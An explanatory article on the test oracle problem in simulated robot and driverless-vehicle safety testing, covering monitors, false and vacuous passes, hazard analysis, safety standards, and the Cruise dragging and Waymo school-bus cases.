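# The test oracle problem in simulated robot safety testing

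## What a passed scenario says

Engineers test robots in simulation before they test them in the physical world, and sometimes instead of it. In a simulated safety test, the robot's control software carries out a task in a virtual kitchen, street, warehouse or field, and the test oracle decides whether it passed or failed. The oracle may be a rule, a program, a statistical model or a person watching a screen. The test oracle problem is the difficulty of telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour once a test has run. It affects household and industrial robots, drones, farm robots and driverless vehicles. A pass means that no check found a problem. The robot's behaviour could still be harmful in ways that nobody thought to check for, that the simulator could not represent, or that fell within the limits the engineers set.

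### From scenario to verdict

A scenario is one simulated situation, with its surroundings, other agents and task, run from start to end. The system under test is the robot, or more often just its control software. *Simulation for Robotics Test Automation* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2021) describes how the simulator and the control software interact. The simulator models the robot's body, the terrain, obstacles, lighting and weather around it, and how these affect each other. At a fixed interval, it sends synthetic sensor readings to the control software, which processes them like real ones and returns motor commands. The simulator applies the commands, advances the simulated world by one small time step and computes the next readings. The control software can run on the same machine as the simulator or on the robot's own embedded hardware. Using the robot's hardware is slower and more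 expensive, but it also tests whether the software and hardware work together.

While this loop runs, the test system logs values such as positions, speeds, contacts and task states for the oracle to check. In an automated test, the oracle usually consists of several monitors, which are programs that read these values and raise an alarm when the robot breaks a stated property. A practitioner interviewed for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), by Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, described a simple monitor in which the robot logged each of its resets and a program checked the logs for unexpected ones. If no monitor raises an alarm, the run passes. Some schemes allow other verdicts, such as inconclusive or invalid, for runs that broke down or never reached the situation of interest.

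Plenty of simulated testing is less formal than this. A developer watches the simulated robot and judges by eye whether it did anything odd, so the developer is the oracle. Of the 82 robotics developers in Afzal and colleagues' 2019 survey, about 84% had used simulation for testing, and 61% of those had tried to make it part of their automated tests. Automating a test removes the one observer who might notice a harm that nobody had written down.

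Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the arrangement a compact form. They define a test as a 4-tuple,

θ = (S, E, T, O).

S is the subject, meaning everything that belongs to the system under test, including code, trained models, sensor interfaces and even a particular configuration. E is the environment, meaning everything outside S. No simulator models all of E, so engineers choose a fraction of it, E_test, to simulate. T is the task, a sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ). O is the oracle, a function that returns 1 if the expected and actual behaviour are equal and 0 if they differ.

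Requiring the actual behaviour to equal the expected behaviour works for a function that adds two numbers, but nobody can write down the one correct trajectory for a robot crossing a room. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge this when they require engineers to model behaviours at "a sufficient abstraction" before comparing them. One way to read this requirement is to replace the single expected behaviour with a set A of acceptable behaviours and have the oracle return 1 whenever the actual behaviour falls inside A. The oracle problem is then to decide which behaviours belong in A, and according to the roadmap, that work can be only partly automated.

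### How the problem got its name

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. At that time, the standard test consisted of a starting state, a procedure, and a comparison of the result with one known in advance. In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker challenged the comparison step in a paper on programs she called "nontestable". *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the website of the testing teacher Cem Kaner, recounts her argument that a full oracle is rarely attainable in practice and may not exist, so testers rely on partial ones. For example, a tester who can't multiply 1.465732 by 2.74312 in her head still knows that 7,000,000 is wrong. Both names are still in use, and Patel and Hierons (2017) used "oracle problem" and "non-testable" together to label their survey of the field.

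Doug Hoffman took the argument further at a software quality conference in 1998, and his version bears most directly on robots. Even if a tester specifies the starting state, the inputs and the expected outputs, and the outputs match, the program may have misbehaved in some other way. It may have taken ten hours to return 4 for 2 + 2, corrupted memory, deleted a file, or sent an email that nobody asked for. Hoffman held that nobody can fully specify the end state of a system, because too many variables might turn out to be relevant, so every oracle is incomplete. The essay adds that a person testing by hand would probably notice the ten-hour delay, while an automated test, or a person following a detailed script exactly, would pass the program.

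*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the reference survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concern specified oracles, which compare behaviour with a formal specification. Another 245 concern derived oracles, which draw on some other source, such as an earlier version of the program. Implicit oracles, which catch obvious faults like a crash, account for 76. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge. Barr and colleagues also point out that researchers have worked for decades on generating test inputs automatically, with considerable success, but have paid much less attention to judging the results. This imbalance is clear in robot simulation, where a team can generate far more runs overnight than anybody could watch.

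### Why robots make it harder

A robot's task often has no right answer, unlike a payroll calculation. Afzal and colleagues, who interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 robotics companies and institutions, list the lack of an oracle among nine challenges of robot testing. They give the example of a robot that stops 5 centimetres from its commanded position. Sensors and motors are noisy, so the robot will almost never reach the exact spot, and somebody has to decide whether 5 centimetres counts as a fault. One interviewee found it hard to tell bad behaviour from "correct, but strange behavior" that unexpected inputs had produced. Another interviewee's team was testing a camera that measured the relative motion of two vehicles, and they needed a second, independent measurement to check it, which turned out to be extremely expensive. A simulator removes part of this last difficulty because it already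 holds the exact position of everything it models, but somebody still has to decide which positions are acceptable.

The position hasn't changed much since those interviews. For *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) filtered 21,068 search results and added papers by hand to reach 247 on robot testing, which they compared with the international software-testing standards. Simulation is the most common test environment in this literature, with 43 papers against 13 on real-world testing. Chur and colleagues name the oracle problem as one of the field's open challenges: "Often multiple responses can be correct", and correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour are hard to tell apart. Researchers mostly respond by modelling the expected behaviour, describing what should happen in each scenario, or stating properties that must always hold. Each approach moves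 the difficulty into writing the model, description or properties. Some methods need no specified answer and instead compare runs with one another. Chur and colleagues also found that robotics teams often test ad hoc and choose difficult cases from experience, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether they tested enough.

Birchler and colleagues report that no fully automated solution exists for safety and that people still have to assess the result. They also report that safety metrics don't always agree with what people perceive as safe. Either the metrics or the people could be wrong, but either way an engineer can't assume that a passing metric is enough to establish safety.

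### Right and wrong verdicts

Barr and colleagues assess an oracle's verdicts by comparing them with those of an imaginary "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. A real oracle D, judging a behaviour a, is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything acceptable. In general an oracle can't be both. For safety, unsoundness is more serious than incompleteness because it lets harmful behaviour pass, whereas incompleteness wastes engineers' time.

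Nobody is actually hurt in a simulation, so "something harmful happened" needs a definition. A simulated run contains a harm if the same events would have injured somebody or done other damage among the people and objects that the scenario represents. This definition takes the robot's simulated motion as given and concerns only what that motion would have done.

| Verdict | Nothing harmful happened | Something harmful happened |
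|---|---|---|
| Fail | False alarm | Correct fail |
| Pass | Correct pass | False pass (silent if no monitor measured the harm) |

A false alarm is a fail verdict on a run in which nothing harmful happened. A false pass is a pass verdict on a run in which something harmful happened, for whatever reason. The essay on Kaner's site also uses "false alarm", but calls a false pass a "miss".

Some false passes leave evidence. If a monitor measures the force of a gripper on someone's hand but its limit is too high, the log still contains the labeled force. An engineer who later lowers the limit can run the monitor over old logs and find the harm. A silent pass is a false pass in which no monitor measured the harm, so the test record contains no sign of it and gives no one a reason to look again.

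A pass is vacuous when the situation being checked never arose. For example, a monitor for "the robot stops when a child runs into its path" will raise no alarm in a run without a child. The table has no separate cell for vacuous passes because the run may have been harmless or harmful for other reasons. In either case, the pass gives no information about whether the robot would stop for a child.

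### An invented example: the cup of tea

Even careful worked examples leave harms unchecked. Chur and colleagues illustrate their survey with a restaurant robot that must adapt its speed when it carries food or liquids. Their test sends the robot from the kitchen to Table 3. It must plan a collision-free path, avoid moving obstacles, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, stop within 0.3 metres of the table and signal completion. The test omits the requirement to adapt speed to the load, so a robot that spilled soup on a guest while moving at 0.7 metres per second could still pass. Chur and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration and call their list of requirements incomplete, but real lists of requirements are incomplete too.

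The following example and its figures are invented. A wheeled home robot with one arm has to bring hot tea to a person in an armchair. It heats the water on a hob, fills a cup, drives down the hallway, sets the cup on a side table next to the chair, backs away and parks. Three monitors check the record. The collision monitor raises an alarm if the robot hits a person, a wall or furniture. The speed monitor raises one if the robot exceeds 0.8 metres per second, and the task-completion monitor raises one unless the cup is upright on the side table within five minutes. None of them raises an alarm, so the scenario passes.

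Several things could have gone wrong in that run:

- The arm braked sharply beside the chair, and tea slopped over the rim onto the person's forearm. The simulator models the cup as a solid object with nothing in it, so there was no tea to spill and no skin to scald.
- The robot parked in the hallway, where a second resident who uses a wheelchair could no longer get past to the bathroom. The log contains the parking position to the millimetre, but no monitor relates it to anybody's route.
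- The hob stayed on. The run ended a few seconds after the cup touched the table, long before a pan could boil dry.

The run may equally have been harmless, with a half-full cup, a wide hallway and a cold hob, and the verdict would have been the same.

### From a pass to "no harm"

An engineer who wants to conclude from the pass that the robot caused no harm in this run needs four premises:

1. Every harm that matters is on the project's list of harms.
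2. Each listed harm leaves a trace in something that the simulator represents.
3. The threshold, which is the measured value at which a monitor changes its verdict, separates harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour.
4. The check is correct, and the run exercised it.

A claim about a whole test campaign of hundreds or thousands of runs needs one more:

5. The miss rate is known, meaning how often the oracle passes a run that contained a harm.

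The reasoning for a single run is by contraposition. If the robot had caused a harm that matters, the harm would be on the list and would leave a trace, the trace would cross the threshold, and a correct check would raise an alarm. The check raised no alarm, so the robot caused no such harm. The argument is valid, but if any premise is false, the pass no longer supports the conclusion, even though the conclusion may still be true.

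In the tea scenario, the safety argument fails because the list of hazards didn't include the robot blocking the hallway. The designers considered what the robot might hit and how fast it might go, but not where it would stand afterwards. More accurate simulated physics or a stricter speed limit wouldn't have helped.

Even if the scald had been on the list, the oracle could still have missed it, because the simulator doesn't model liquid. The oracle's verdict on a run w is D(r(w)), where r(w) is the record of that run. Two runs might differ only in how full the cup is, with the tea staying in the cup in one and spilling on a person's arm in the other. Their records would be identical, r(w₁) = r(w₂), so D would give both runs the same verdict, and one of those verdicts would be wrong. No improvement to D can fix this unless the record also changes.

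Engineers can respond with a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for the harm and that the simulator can compute. For a spill, they might measure the cup's tilt and raise an alarm above 20 degrees. But a cup filled to the brim spills well below that angle, and a cup with a lid may tilt much further without spilling, so the same threshold can produce false passes in one household and false alarms in another.

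A check can fail even when the right harm is on the list and the right quantity is in the simulator, as the hob example shows. Suppose the project adds a monitor for the rule "if the robot turns the hob on, it turns the hob off before the run ends". To save computing time, somebody then starts the scenario with the tea already in the cup and the hob already on. The robot never turns the hob on in this run, so the rule never applies, the monitor reports no violation, and the pass is both vacuous and false. A vacuous pass is not always false. If the rule had covered every way a hob can be left on, a run that never triggered it would have been free of that harm. But engineers find out whether a rule covers every way mostly by seeing it triggered, which did not happen in this run.

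If the first four premises held strictly in every run, the miss rate would be zero. In practice they hold only to some degree, so the miss rate has to be estimated over the whole campaign. Let N be the number of runs, h the share of them that contain a given kind of harm, and s the oracle's sensitivity, the share of those harmful runs that it marks as failures. Ignoring false alarms, the team should expect N·h·s fails and N·h·(1 − s) false passes. With 10,000 runs, 100 of them harmful, a sensitivity of 0.9 gives 90 fails and 10 false passes. A sensitivity of zero, as for the scald in a simulator without liquid, gives no fails and 100 false passes. A campaign with no fails could therefore mean that the robot never spills or that the oracle never detects spills, and the number of runs does not help distinguish the two. A safety case, the structured argument for a system's safety that standards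 such as UL 4600 call for, has the same ambiguity whenever it cites a count of passes.

Two other doubts about simulated testing are better known than these five premises, and people easily confuse them with the oracle problem. One is whether the simulator resembles the world, which roboticists call the reality gap. The other is whether the team ran the right scenarios. Birchler et al. and Chur et al. both treat the reality gap as a separate challenge, and Chur et al. also discuss the coverage of unusual situations separately. Even if a simulator reproduced friction, sensor noise and motor lag perfectly, and the team ran the tea task in every home in the country, the robot in the hallway would still pass, because no monitor checks where it parks in relation to a wheelchair. Conversely, a faultless oracle can give the correct verdict on a motion that the physical robot would never have made.

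The doubts are hardest to tell apart where the simulator leaves something out, as it leaves out the tea. The roadmap's notation helps to separate them. Birchler and colleagues ask which aspects of the physical world engineers can leave out of the environment E_test and, separately, how realistically they can simulate what remains. If engineers simulate something inaccurately, they get a wrong value, such as a braking distance that is 5 centimetres too short, and can discover the error by measuring the real robot. But an omitted aspect has no simulated value to check, so the scald would be missing from the record even if the simulated and measured braking distances matched perfectly.

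## Which harms are listed and given a monitor

The first premise behind a pass is that every harm that matters is on the project's list, which safety engineers call the hazard log. The log records the ways the robot could cause harm, usually with a rating of how severe and how likely each one is. An entry can raise an alarm only if somebody turns it into a safety requirement, turns the requirement into a property that a program can check, and writes a monitor that runs in the right scenarios. If a harm is lost at any of these steps, the test results look the same as if nobody had thought of it.

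### From the hazard log to the monitor

The blocked hallway from the tea example is a useful harm to follow, because the simulator already holds what a program would need to detect it. Suppose that somebody on the team thinks of it before the next round of tests and writes in the log: "Robot stands where a resident needs to pass." (The details that follow are invented, like the rest of the example.)

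The team then rates the entry for severity. If the scale counts only bodily injury, a resident being unable to reach the bathroom scores close to zero, and the team closes the entry without writing a requirement.

If the entry stays on the hazard list, it should become a requirement such as "The robot shall not obstruct walkways." The team may instead leave the problem to the owner by adding a line to the manual about choosing a good parking place. That is a legitimate way to treat a hazard, but no simulated test will then check for it. Alternatively, an engineer thinking of navigation may add "while moving" to the requirement, which leaves out the parked robot.

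No program can compute "obstruct", so a test engineer has to write a more definite condition, such as "Whenever the robot has stood still for more than 60 seconds away from its charding dock, at least 90 centimetres of free width remain beside it." This covers a blocked hallway, but not a robot that leaves 90 centimetres of hallway free and stands in front of the bathroom door.

A programmer finally writes the monitor, which needs the floor plan and the robot's position. The team treats parking as a navigation problem, so it switches the monitor on only for navigation scenarios. But the tea scenario is filed under manipulation, so the monitor doesn't run when the robot parks in the hallway again, and the robot still passes.

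Harms can be lost at each of four steps, and the losses compound. Let H be the set of harms that matter. Let L be the harms in H that are recorded in the log, R those covered by a requirement, P those expressed as a checkable property, and M those checked by a monitor running in the scenario. Leaving aside checks that testers add on their own initiative, M ⊆ P ⊆ R ⊆ L ⊆ H. A pass covers only the harms in M. If a project starts with 40 harms and keeps 90% of them at each step, it has monitors for 40 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 26.

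A team can find three of the four losses without running any tests, by writing next to each log entry which monitor covers it and in which scenarios. In practice this bookkeeping is hard. Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 testing experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. One considered it hardly feasible to trace scenarios through every layer of development and testing with current manual processes. Another's team was struggling to work out how test cases relate to scenarios, because conventional test cases describe signals and scenarios describe traffic. The bookkeeping can't reveal the fourth loss, between H and L, because it covers only harms that were entered in the log.

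### How engineers make the list

Hazard analysis is the general name for methodical ways of filling the log. One old method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), combines each intended behaviour with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) applies it to a car's automatic speed control. The intended behaviour "braking for a stationary vehicle ahead" gives no braking when needed, too little braking, too much braking, and acceleration instead of braking. The resulting hazards are that the car runs into the vehicle ahead or that another vehicle runs into the car from behind.

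An analyst who combines the tea robot's instruction "turn off the hob" with the guide word "no" finds the burning pan at once. Combining "park in the hallway" with the guide words gives a robot that doesn't park, or that stops too early or too late. But the robot blocks the wheelchair by parking exactly where its designers told it to, so these deviations don't include the harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima require analysts to examine the specified behaviour itself as well as deviations from it. Guide words don't help with that part, because it depends on someone thinking of the second resident.

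System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts instead with losses. The analysts and the people affected agree on which losses are unacceptable. The analysts then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, that issue commands. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. In the tea example, "park here" is a dangerous command when "here" is somebody's only way to the bathroom. The analysts will identify that danger only if "a resident can't move around the home" is on their list of losses, so STPA's results depend on who helped write that list.

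The car industry has tried to deal with incomplete lists through its standards. ISO 26262, its functional safety standard, concerns harm from malfunctions, meaning failures or behaviour that the design did not intend. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this implicitly treats a system that perfectly implements its design as safe. ISO 21448, published in 2022, drops that assumption and deals with "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do.

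Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain the standard's causal chain with a braking example. The insufficiency is an object detector that misses too many obstacles. Bad weather or an unusual-looking obstacle triggers it, and the car fails to brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. If a stopped vehicle is ahead, this becomes a hazardous event, and harm follows unless somebody prevents it, for instance if the driver ahead pulls away.

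ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The standard asks developers to test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep searching once the vehicles are in use. They continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

Simulated exploration is good at finding unknown scenarios, but not unlisted harms. Suppose a team generates a million random traffic situations and the car hits a cyclist in one of them. The collision monitor raises an alarm, and the team learns about the scenario. If the car stops safely in front of a fire station in another situation and stays there, nothing raises an alarm unless somebody has already listed blocked fire engines as a harm. Koopman and Widen read the standard as assuming that losses will mostly come from crashes.

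### What safety checks found in nine systems

How much a longer list of checks finds can partly be measured. Robustness testing usually means feeding software bad inputs and seeing whether it crashes. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center reported figures on how many bugs this misses if nobody also checks safety invariants. An invariant is a computable property that must always hold for the system to be safe, such as a speed limit.

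The team recorded the messages that a robot's software components exchange during a demonstration or a unit test. They then replayed each recording with altered values in individual fields, which kept the order of the messages realistic but made some of their contents unrealistic. Checkers used the logs to determine whether each invariant had held. Simple invariants included limits on speed or joint angle and minimum rates at which a component must send messages. Complex invariants involved time or the system's earlier state. For example, the robot must come to a full stop within two seconds of the emergency brake engaging.

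Five of the nine systems were proprietary and had already worked in a simulated or real operating environment. The other four were open source.

| System | Type | Unique bugs | Found only by a safety check | Of these, complex checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unmanned ground vehicle | 27 | 22 | 11 |
| B | Search-and-rescue robot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Robot middleware | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| D | Robot middleware | 1 | 1 | 0 |
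| E | Human-assistance robot | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ArduPilot | Drone platform | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Fetch | Warehouse robot | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| TurtleBot | Small development rover | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Niryo One | Robot arm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns add up to 38 of 75 bugs that crash checking alone would have missed. System A accounts for most of them, since 22 of its 27 bugs were found only through an invariant. It was also the only proprietary system whose developers supplied a concrete safety specification. For the others, the team worked out invariants from functional specifications, online documentation or the robot's normal behaviour. For instance, they treated a gap between messages of three times the normal maximum as suspicious. These improvised checks still found at least one problem in every system. The Fetch arm bent several joints past their documented limits, and the Niryo arm hit its own body.

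The figures don't show that the written specification explains the difference between System A's 22 of 27 and the 16 of 48 in the other eight systems. The systems differ in size, purpose and maturity, and the team didn't count bugs in the same way throughout. For the mature systems, it counted each complete, diagnosed report to the developers as one bug. For the rest, it estimated the number by counting each combination of a testing scenario and an altered field as a separate bug. The paper's text also disagrees with its table on systems B and C; for example, the text gives C three bugs instead of eight. All the tests were robustness tests with corrupted messages, so the share of bugs that crash checking would miss in ordinary scenarios could be quite different.

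The study also doesn't measure how many harms the invariants missed. Zizyte and colleagues concede that, without a specification, they may have overlooked properties that the developers intended but never told them about. The results show that a list containing only "the software doesn't crash" is far too short, but not how long an adequate list would be.

In System E, the testers' self-collision oracle correctly detected that the robot could strike itself. They reported the bug to the developers, who didn't fix it. The robot later struck itself in use and damaged its end effector, the tool or hand at the end of its arm, beyond repair. Elsewhere the paper states that developers fixed every bug reported to them, though that sentence may concern only some of the systems.

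### The Cruise dragging of October 2023

A collision is the obvious harm to list for driverless vehicles. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked hard but struck her. After stopping, it lost track of her and pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

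Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman (2024) and others have since used the published findings, which include a redacted 86-page technical analysis. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found three errors behind the car's second movement. The system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. As a result, the car drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

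In a simulation of these events, an ordinary collision monitor would raise an alarm at the first impact, and the run would fail. An engineer reviewing the failures may set this one aside because another driver caused the impact and the car braked as hard as it could. If the simulation stops at the first contact, as it might to save computing time, the dragging never takes place. If the run continues, the dragging does not increase the collision count.

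A team that wants to catch the second movement needs a separate log entry for it. Koopman and Widen nearly state the requirement when they call it "highly problematic" for a vehicle to move before establishing where the person it has just struck is. A checkable version might be "After contact with a person, the vehicle stays at rest until the person is clear of it." The monitor would have to take the person's position from the simulator, because the car's own estimate was one of the things that went wrong.

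Koopman and Widen reject what they describe as Cruise's attempt to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Quinn Emanuel's investigation doesn't settle whether anyone at Cruise had listed this harm. As Dan Luu notes in a summary, the safety processes for Cruise's vehicles were outside the firm's mandate.

### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

Nobody was hurt in the second case. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early.

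Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and moved the car on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

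A collision monitor would raise no alarm in any such encounter. A test suite with monitors for collisions and for holding up buses, but none for the stop arm, could score the faulty release higher than its predecessor. The missing property is that the car doesn't pass a school bus while the stop arm is out. This is easy to write, and a traffic simulator can represent every position and state it involves.

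Waymo installed the corrected software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district counted five in November after the updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the district had documented 23 by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

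The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gives preliminary findings on one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January, then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause. It later added an incident of 25 March to the same investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

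Most recently, in November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

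The definition of harm used so far requires injury or other damage. A car that passes a bus with no child in the road causes neither, so under that definition an alarm would be false. Engineers would still want the alarm, because whether a child steps out at that moment is a matter of luck, and a test that detects only injuries will miss most of the runs in which the car behaved dangerously. This is why hazard logs and ISO 21448 cover hazardous behaviour as well as harm. NHTSA's recall documents likewise describe the consequence of passing a bus as an increased risk of collision, and the agency gave a similar reason in a 2026 recall of Waymo software that could drive into closed freeway construction zones.

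### Which harms count as safety

Both cases stem from a disagreement about which harms belong on the list. ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage of persons", and ISO 21448 adopts its definitions of risk and safety. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. Koopman and Widen would add "negative societal externalities" and damage to the robot itself. Instead of treating safety as minimising a single quantity, they would require a system to satisfy a set of constraints that the people affected have a say in.

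On the narrower view, an automated vehicle is good enough when its total risk is lower than that of human drivers. Total risk is R = Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th kind of injury and sᵢ is its severity. The industry calls this criterion a positive risk balance, and according to Koopman and Widen it is the main one that Waymo and Cruise have promoted in public. Waymo relied on this criterion during the school-bus recall, when the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

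There is a serious argument here. Rules about stop arms exist to prevent injuries, and if a fleet injures far fewer children than the drivers it replaces, keeping it off the road over broken rules could leave more children hurt. Human drivers are a poor standard of comparison, too. In the January incident six vehicles passed the bus, and only one of them was Waymo's. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. (These counts don't show who is safer, because human drivers also meet far more buses.)

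Koopman and Widen answer with cases in which the outcome seems unacceptable even though the total looks acceptable. If automation halved road deaths overall but doubled pedestrian deaths, R would fall, yet many people would still reject the result. Similarly, a car that rolls through stop signs might have fewer rear-end collisions, but regulators have already required a recall of software that rolled through them at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

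Koopman and Widen's real cases include driverless cars that got in the way of San Francisco's emergency services. The city's responders first reported 55 such incidents, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Many of the cars had stopped because they couldn't handle the situation safely, which is the cautious thing to do if collisions are the only concern. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, so they would add nothing to R as a company would normally measure it. Koopman and Widen argue that the incidents still created a risk by delaying and distracting crews.

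Waymo and its regulator, NHTSA, are asking different questions about the same collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car on her way to school, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14. That comparison puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, so it doesn't assess how the car was driving before the child appeared. NHTSA is asking about that earlier driving, including how the car is meant to behave near a school at drop-off time, among other things.

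The wider view has a practical advantage for a test oracle, regardless of who is right about ethics. R is an average over a fleet and a long period, so no single run can satisfy or violate it. It is also slow to reflect a software change. Waymo's record with earlier releases could provide little evidence of what the August release would do at a school bus. By contrast, a monitor can often check a constraint directly. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software estimates.

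Some of the harms Koopman and Widen want to include can't become monitors for a single run. They note that 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. An unfair pattern like this exists only across many trips, so somebody has to look for it in the whole test campaign or in the field. The wider definition also gives more people a say in what counts as a loss, and Koopman and Widen offer no procedure for deciding when those people disagree. Koopman also co-wrote the 2021 robustness study, so the two papers aren't independent support for longer lists.

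### Adding to the list from the field

A sceptic can reply that no list will ever be complete, so demanding completeness before release would mean never releasing anything. Koopman and Widen largely agree. They consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk in advance, and their definition of safety engineering includes feedback from vehicles in use. ISO 21448 requires developers to keep looking for new problems during operation, and UL 4600 also calls for field indicators. Some of the experts whom Beringhoff and colleagues interviewed expected that new scenarios would appear only after release and would then have to be added to the tests.

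The school-bus case shows that this can work fairly quickly. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the whole fleet had new software eight weeks after the event. But people outside the company supplied much of the evidence. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October based on a media report from Atlanta, and the Austin school district had cameras on its buses. A resident stuck behind a parked robot has no camera and no regulator to call, and may simply push the robot aside.

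Field reports also have to be complete. According to Luu's summary, Cruise's leadership and more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The summary also mentions a plan to disclose this. Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles that morning, and three weeks later the department suspended its driverless permits, in part because it said Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement at the meeting. A regulator told only about the first impact would have learned of a collision, a harm already on every list, but not of the dragging.

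Rare hazards limit what field reports can achieve even when everyone reports candidly. Koopman and Widen warn of a "heavy tail", meaning many different hazards that each occur very rarely. If 1,000 unlisted hazards each caused an incident once in 10 million miles, together they would cause one every 10,000 miles. Finding and fixing ten of them would lower the rate by only 1%. If just ten hazards caused all the incidents, fixing those ten would lower the same rate to zero. A team that has just fixed its first few unlisted hazards doesn't know which situation it is in.

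How the team words a new entry also affects which failures its monitor catches. After the autumn of 2025, an engineer could have added a monitor for the fault that Waymo had found, which would raise an alarm whenever the car drives on because it calculates that it is blocking a school bus. In a simulation of the January encounter, that monitor would not raise an alarm, because the car drove on after a wrong answer from a person in Michigan. A monitor for the plain rule, that the car doesn't pass while the stop arm is out, would raise an alarm in both cases.

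## What the simulator can measure

A monitor can read only the values that the simulator computes, so the second premise behind a pass is that each listed harm can be detected from those values. Whether it can depends on the kind of harm. A simulator stores the exact position of every object in the scene, but it has no value for how frightened a person is. Between these extremes, engineers mostly use proxy measures, some of which are much better than others.

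### From positions to fear

Positions, speeds and contacts are the easiest to check. A physics simulator uses them to calculate the next time step, so a collision monitor only has to read them. Loss of access can also be checked from positions, although simulators don't normally have a variable for "the resident can't reach the bathroom". The check can search for a path from the bedroom to the bathroom for a body the size of a wheelchair. This is a better proxy than the free width beside the parked robot, and it would also catch a robot standing in front of the bathroom door.

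Simulated contact forces can be unreliable because they can depend on the simulator's time step. Robot simulators usually treat objects as rigid and compute whatever force keeps them from passing through each other. Suppose that a 2-kilogram forearm moving at 0.5 metres per second hits a person's hand and stops. It loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 newton-second of momentum. If the simulator resolves the impact within one time step of 1 millisecond, the force over that step is 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 newtons. With a step of 10 milliseconds, it is 100 newtons. A real hand deforms, so the impact lasts for a time that depends on flesh and bone. Engineers can try to model that softness, or they can use the arm's speed and mass at the moment of contact as a proxy, since these depend far less on the time step. But this proxy doesn't capture the danger of a robot pressing slowly against somebody who can't step back.

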